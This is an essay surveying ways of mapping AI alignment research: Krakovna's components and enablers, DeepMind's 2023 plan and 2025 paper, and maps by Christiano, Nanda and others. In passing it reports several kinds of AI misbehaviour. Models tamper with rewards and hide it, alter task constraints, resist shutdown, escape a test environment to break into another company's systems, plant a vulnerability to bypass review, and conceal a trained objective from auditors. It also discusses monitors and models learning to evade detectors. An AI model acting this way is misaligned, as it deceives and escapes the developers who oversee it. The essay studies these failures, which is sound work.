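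In 2022 Krakovna wrote that tampering was not yet an issue for existing systems. This is now out of date, although the clearest evidence comes from artificial tests. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports that Denison and colleagues found language models tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials built to make it possible, and trying to hide it in seven of those 45. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s tool-use tasks, o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes tried to change a task's constraints instead of meeting them, especially when the task was hard.

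Krakovna also expects AI systems to seek power, meaning that they prefer situations that give them more options or influence. Avoiding shutdown is a special case, since a system can't achieve anything once it is switched off. She cites theoretical results showing that most kinds of goals create such incentives, even for some agents that don't optimise perfectly.

Behavioural evidence about shutdown is easy to misread. In a gridworld that tests whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a top score, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect. Conversely, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team traced a model's apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions.

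### Foundations

Researchers need an account of what it means for a system to have goals before they can say that it is preserving itself or seeking power. One approach uses causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's decisions to its reward. For the help-desk assistant that earned points for closed tickets, the customer's patience lies on such a path, because a customer who gives up stops replying and the ticket closes. A developer who drew the diagram could have found this problem before training.

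Most theories of agents assume a clear boundary between an agent and its environment, like the one between a chess player and the board. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so it has to reason about a world that contains itself, and its own parts may act as separate agents. Krakovna thought that existing systems had a clear boundary but that one would be hard to enforce for a general AI system. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation.

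Foundational research also covers how agents represent the world. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, any agent would learn certain concepts because of how the world is. If this is true, AI systems will probably acquire concepts like people's, which would make the systems easier to interpret and instruct.

Richens, Abel and colleagues at DeepMind later proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

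For example, suppose a robot has to deal with a sticky door. Researchers let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most three times in ten pushes, or it opens more than three times. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. The researchers then raise the threshold until the robot switches goals. The threshold at which it switches shows roughly how often the door opens.

Suppose the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals with up to n successive sub-goals. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

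√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an outcome happens half the time, its probability can be estimated to within about 0.11 from the choices of an agent that does at least 80% as well as possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals. For an agent that does only 10% as well as possible, the estimate is still within 0.1 if its goals have up to 501 sub-goals. Agents that make long plans therefore need an accurate world model even if those plans usually fail. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a world model from such an agent's choices.

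They suggest that developers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. In a simulated environment with 20 states, their method worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumes that the agent can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

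The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. It also doesn't settle the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the researchers supply the list of states. An agent could predict the door perfectly without having anything like a person's concept of a door.

### Three hard cases

Krakovna puts impact measures under incentives because they come from the study of side effects. But to change an agent's behaviour, developers have to build the measure into its training, usually as an impact penalty. For example, a robot might lose points if a room ends up different from how it would have been had the robot done nothing. The penalty brings the design specification closer to the ideal one, which is the goal of outer alignment, one of her components. Krakovna's description of the incentives enabler also includes agent designs that avoid bad incentives, and it is hard to distinguish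 these designs from work on a component.

Shah and Farquhar instead list a similar method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), under amplified oversight, their name for scalable oversight. In MONA, an agent optimises only for its immediate reward, while an overseer approves or disapproves of each step based on its expected long-term effects. The agent then has no incentive to set up a reward hack over several steps, even one the overseer couldn't detect. MONA removes a bad incentive, as an impact penalty does, and Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that it is an alternative to their usual approach of strengthening the overseer.

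Interpretability's role changes once developers train on its results. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) set out to train a language model to make fewer false claims. Their method uses features inside the model to identify doubtful claims, then uses those features to reward the model so that it learns to correct itself. This makes the features part of the design specification, as a judge's verdicts are in debate training. Krakovna anticipated this when she suggested interpretability as a source of feedback on a deceptive model's reasoning.

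Many safety researchers oppose training of this kind. A model trained to pass a lie detector might become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses, and developers could no longer use the detector to find out which. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* accepts that the concern is serious but defends studying the method. If developers keep a probe fixed during training, they can probably train a new one afterwards. Retraining the probe every hundred steps is more worrying, because it may teach the model representations that no probe can read. The post also questions whether interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test.

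*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the case against simple versions of this training but argues that human brains do something similar. People can feel good just because they believe a distant friend is happy, so a belief inside the brain can trigger a reward.

ELK is hard to place for much the same reason. Krakovna lists it under outer alignment but says it could also expose deception, which she discusses under inner alignment. Developers could use the model's reports to decide its rewards, or use them only to audit the finished system. In the second role, ELK would work like an interpretability tool.

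The line between components and enablers therefore mostly separates ways of using a result, and it doesn't sort research projects very well. A probe, an impact measure or an honest reporter belongs to a component when it helps determine what a system learns, and it is an enabler when it helps people understand or check the system. Foundations are the easiest to classify, since a result like the world-model theorem can't be part of a reward function.

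The best defence of Krakovna's distinction is that developers need to decide early which tools will shape a system and which will only check it. A good result on a lie detector is evidence that training worked if the detector was left out of training, but much weaker evidence if developers trained against it, because the system may have learned only to pass that test. The distinction helps developers make this decision when they apply it to how tools are used.

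Calling something an enabler also raises the question of what it enables. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how few features they needed to do it. Google DeepMind now thinks the team would have progressed much faster by testing them on useful tasks. The team might have turned to those tests sooner if it had asked at the start which component a better autoencoder would help and how to tell whether it did.

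## Later versions of the map, and other maps of the field

In March 2023 Krakovna and Shah used the distinction between components and enablers in slides explaining the DeepMind alignment team's plan. Krakovna posted the slides on 7 March. The original title described them as the team's strategy, but she changed it after some readers thought the slides covered everything the team had considered on the subject. The slides gave the team's view, and DeepMind did not officially endorse them.

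The team expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to come from large models fine-tuned on human ratings. They thought the most likely cause of a catastrophe would be a mix of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, with slightly more of the latter. In this scenario, the system would seek power and hide that it was doing so. To prevent this, the team wanted to steer the training process. For example, if raters reward a model for a deceptive answer, developers can go back to that point in training and train the model differently.

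Developers need good training methods, and they need to notice when training goes wrong. In their slides, Krakovna and Shah described components as work to "build aligned models" and enablers as work to "detect models with dangerous properties". Under outer alignment, they listed scalable oversight and process-based feedback, which means rating the steps a system takes and not just the result. Under inner alignment, they listed mitigating goal misgeneralization and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The enablers included mechanistic interpretability, questioning a model to see whether its answers are consistent, and tests for dangerous abilities.

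This changes what an enabler is, although the slides repeat the 2022 definition, that enablers make the components easier to get right. A test of whether a model can break into computers helps developers judge how bad things would be if the reward were wrong, but it doesn't help anyone write a better reward. That is closer to assurance in the 2018 taxonomy than to anything in the 2022 post. Two of the three original enablers, foundations and understanding bad incentives, no longer had entries, but a project on causal models of agents was still on the team's list.

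Krakovna and Shah also applied the division to DeepMind's teams. They said that the Scalable Alignment team, under Geoffrey Irving, mostly worked on components, while Shah's Alignment team and Allan Dafoe's Strategy and Governance team mostly worked on enablers. But Shah's team also ran the project on goal misgeneralization, which is classed as a component in the plan, and Dafoe's team spent some of its time on relations with other institutions, which involves neither building models nor detecting anything about them.

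The slides then compare the plan with OpenAI's. Both companies used similar training methods, relying on scalable oversight that built on human ratings. But Krakovna and Shah were less confident than OpenAI that the components would work by default, so they relied more on enablers such as interpretability and capability tests.

One commenter liked the plan but thought "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem than a line of research. That seems fair, since the team could name specific methods for outer alignment, such as debate, but had little beyond red-teaming for inner alignment.

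Krakovna's own wording changed too, from outer and inner alignment in her abstract for Tufts University to reward design and generalization in the one for the University of Maryland. Neither abstract is dated, but the Tufts one lists her employer as DeepMind and the Maryland one as Google DeepMind, which Google formed in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its AI groups. The Maryland abstract is therefore no older than that, and the Tufts one is probably earlier.

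The new pair of terms avoids some of the trouble Shah pointed out in January 2023. Developers can design rewards and study generalization without first deciding what the reward would have been outside training. Krakovna may have chosen the terms for this reason, or she may just have wanted ones that students would find easier.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 paper

By February 2025 the word "components" had lost its special meaning: *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team* used it for every part of Google DeepMind's technical approach, including interpretability. Two months later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) used "enablers" for a different set of things. Krakovna and Turner were both core contributors to that paper. Turner had objected to the whole plan of solving outer and inner alignment, and neither "outer alignment"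 nor "inner alignment" appears in the paper's section headings.

Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose cause the system could in principle have predicted. If a chatbot jokes about death with someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, that is a mistake and not misalignment.

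Their first line of defence, training an aligned model, closely resembles the old components. Amplified oversight is meant to prevent specification gaming by improving the feedback. Robust training is meant to prevent goal misgeneralization by finding situations where the model would behave badly and adding them to its training.

One of their examples is much like Shah's quiz. A developer rewards an AI for every change to a program that goes live. The AI writes efficient code, but with tests that are too easy to pass. Once it has more freedom, it plants a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. Shah and colleagues list two possible reasons, a flawed reward and flawed goals inside the model, and admit that such reasons may not be clearly separable. They don't need to separate them, because better oversight could catch the weak tests and robust training could discourage shortcuts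 however the failure is classified.

The second line of defence is designed for cases where the first has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limiting its access, monitoring what it does, and stepping in if necessary. This brings back the part of assurance that the 2022 post omitted.

The paper's enablers are interpretability, uncertainty and safer design patterns, and they can strengthen either line of defence. For example, estimates of a model's uncertainty help developers choose new training cases. They also help determine when a monitor that uses little compute should pass a case to a more capable one. In 2022 Krakovna had placed uncertainty about goals under a component, as a suggested remedy for goal misgeneralization.

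Assurance is again separate work, in which people test whether the defences are good enough. Shah and colleagues describe one such test, in which one team trained a language model to have an objective and hide it. Other teams then tried to find the objective with interpretability tools and other methods. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. The result is more encouraging for developers who audit their own models than for outsiders.

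| Work | 2022 post | 2023 plan | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable (later amplified) oversight | Component: outer alignment | Component: outer alignment | First line of defence |
| Mitigating goal misgeneralization | Component: inner alignment | Component: inner alignment | First line of defence, as robust training |
| Uncertainty | Remedy under inner alignment | No entry | Enabler |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Enabler | Enabler | Enabler |
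| Understanding bad incentives | Enabler | No entry | Partly under safer design patterns, an enabler |
| Foundations | Enabler | No entry | Left out |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No entry | Enabler | Misuse and assurance |
| Red-teaming | No entry | Component: inner alignment | Misuse and assurance |
| Monitoring and access limits | No entry | No entry | Second line of defence, and misuse |

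Only interpretability stayed in the same group throughout. Shah and colleagues distinguish between using it to understand a model and using it to control one, and expect it to be most valuable for understanding because most other machine learning techniques already aim at control. That is a good reason to keep it among the enablers.

They also share the worry about training against a lie detector, and warn that developers may not want to use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. Krakovna and Shah were less worried about this in their 2023 slides. They hoped that training against their own techniques would show whether models learn to deceive them, and that any deception they found would at least be a useful demonstration for decision-makers.

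Shah and colleagues dropped foundations because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want methods that developers can add to current training at short notice. They say agent foundations isn't mature enough for this, but they still think it is worth funding for the longer term.

Process-based feedback has moved further than the table shows. In 2023, it was a component, under outer alignment. One such method is MONA, in which an overseer approves each step an agent takes. The 2025 paper puts MONA under safer design patterns, which makes it an enabler, but Shah and Farquhar had moved it to amplified oversight by July 2026. Feedback on an agent's steps has always been part of how developers train the agent, so the 2023 and 2026 placements seem better. MONA differs from methods that strengthen the overseer, but that doesn't make it an enabler in Krakovna's original sense.

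### Four other maps

Paul Christiano drew a wider map three years before Krakovna's post. In *AI alignment landscape* (2019), he starts from the problem of "making AI go well". According to Shah's comment on the post, Christiano first divides this problem into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Alignment means a system is trying to do what people want, and competence means it is good at what it tries to do.

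Aligned systems may cost more to build than unaligned ones. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, calls the extra cost the alignment tax. Technical research can lower the tax, and this branch of his tree eventually leads to outer and inner alignment. Policy can make developers more willing or able to pay it, and can help society cope with AI's impacts. Shah's example is the concern over publishing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That concern gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when to withhold a model.

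Christiano's tree clearly shows why someone might work on a narrow problem, because each branch leads back to the overall goal. But it obscures work that helps in several places. For example, methods for looking inside a model appear under inner alignment, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* he is optimistic about using them there. They could also help with outer alignment, by assisting the human judge in a debate. Krakovna's separate group for enablers makes these multiple uses easier to see.

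Neel Nanda's *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* (2021) sorts research by motivation. Nanda had found the field confusing at first, and he wanted to explain why people with the same general aim worked on things as different as decision theory and training models to summarise text. Some researchers start from a particular way that AI could cause a catastrophe, some have an agenda for building safe AGI, some want to clear up basic confusions, and some try to bring more people into the field. A fifth group works on things that look useful on many different views of the future, and Nanda puts interpretability in this group.

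He admits that a lot of work fits several of his groups, and he expected other researchers to find the scheme "reasonable but controversial". The overlap matters less than it would in Krakovna's scheme, since two people can run the same experiment for different reasons. Knowing those reasons helps a reader understand what each person would count as success, but doesn't help much in judging whether the experiment contributes to an aligned system.

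A large survey led from Peking University instead organizes the field by the order in which developers work. Forward alignment is the training of aligned systems. Backward alignment is gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the systems accordingly. Like Krakovna, the survey uses the word "components", in its case for these two halves, but much of backward alignment would count as enablers in her division or fall outside it.

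The survey treats interpretability as one of four objectives of alignment, along with robustness, controllability and ethicality. Krakovna instead values interpretability because it helps people achieve alignment. Under her definition, a system that nobody understands is aligned as long as it pursues what its designer wants, but by the survey's standard it still falls short. Her definition seems better because it separates the goal from the evidence that it has been met. In practice the difference may be small, since developers who can't understand a system will rarely know that it is aligned.

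*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is more an index of the field than a theory of it. Its entry for Google DeepMind lists the company's safety teams and many of its researchers, names the 2025 paper as the company's public alignment agenda, and refers readers to the sections on interpretability and scalable oversight. Readers can quickly see who is working on what. The review will go out of date sooner than the others, and a list of active agendas can't show which important problems nobody is working on.

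Placing three kinds of work on each map makes the differences clearer. Some maps don't mention all three, so some of these placements are inferences from how the map is organised.

| Map | Sorts by | Debate | Mechanistic interpretability | Monitoring deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna, 2022 | Role in aligning a system | Component: outer alignment | Enabler | No place |
| Christiano, 2019 | Subproblem | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | No clear place; perhaps coping with impacts |
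| Nanda, 2021 | Researchers' motivation | Agenda for building safe AGI | Useful on many views | Depends on the threat |
| Peking University survey | Training or checking | Forward alignment | Backward alignment, and an objective | Backward alignment |
| *Shallow review*, 2025 | Active agenda | Scalable oversight | White-box safety | Control |

Debate is easy to place because it has one main use, giving better feedback in training. The position of interpretability varies much more from map to map, because it has several uses and each map prioritizes a different one.

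Monitoring doesn't fit naturally into the three oldest maps. Christiano, Nanda and Krakovna mainly asked how to give AI the right goals, and monitoring is most useful when that has failed. The *Shallow review* covers it under control, a category for ways of keeping a system safe even if it is misaligned. The 2025 DeepMind paper gives monitoring a large role because it can help in that situation.

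Nanda's map is probably the best starting point for someone deciding whether to enter the field, because disagreements about motivation explain much of what looks strange to outsiders. Christiano's tree is better for weighing technical work against policy. A company about to release a model needs something like the survey's division, which continues past training, and a funder looking for people to support needs the *Shallow review*. Krakovna's map is the most useful of the five for working out what a technical project contributes to an aligned system, but it covers less than most of them.

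Governance is the map's largest omission. A law requiring outside audits of AI companies isn't a component, because it doesn't bring any system's objective closer to what its designer wants. It is an enabler only very indirectly, in that it might encourage better alignment work. Shah and colleagues also leave governance out of their 2025 paper, though they call it at least as important as the technical side. Google DeepMind's short course has a separate part on governance, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. The map had listed those tests as an enabler in 2023, and Shah and colleagues put them mainly under misuse in their paper, two months after the course.

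Krakovna's map covers misuse only in part. If a developer wants a chatbot to refuse to help criminals and it helps one anyway, the chatbot is not doing what its designer wants. This can be an alignment problem on her definition, and better rewards or training might fix it. But if the criminal steals the model and retrains it, the original developer's objective no longer matters, and preventing the theft takes ordinary computer security. Shah and colleagues treat misuse separately because the adversary is a person and not the AI, which makes it easier to see that developers need both better training and computer security.

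Shah and colleagues use "structural risks" for harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by aligning one of the systems better. They put these risks outside the scope of their paper because each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions. Krakovna's map has no place for them either, since both its groups concern the alignment of a single system with its designer's wishes.
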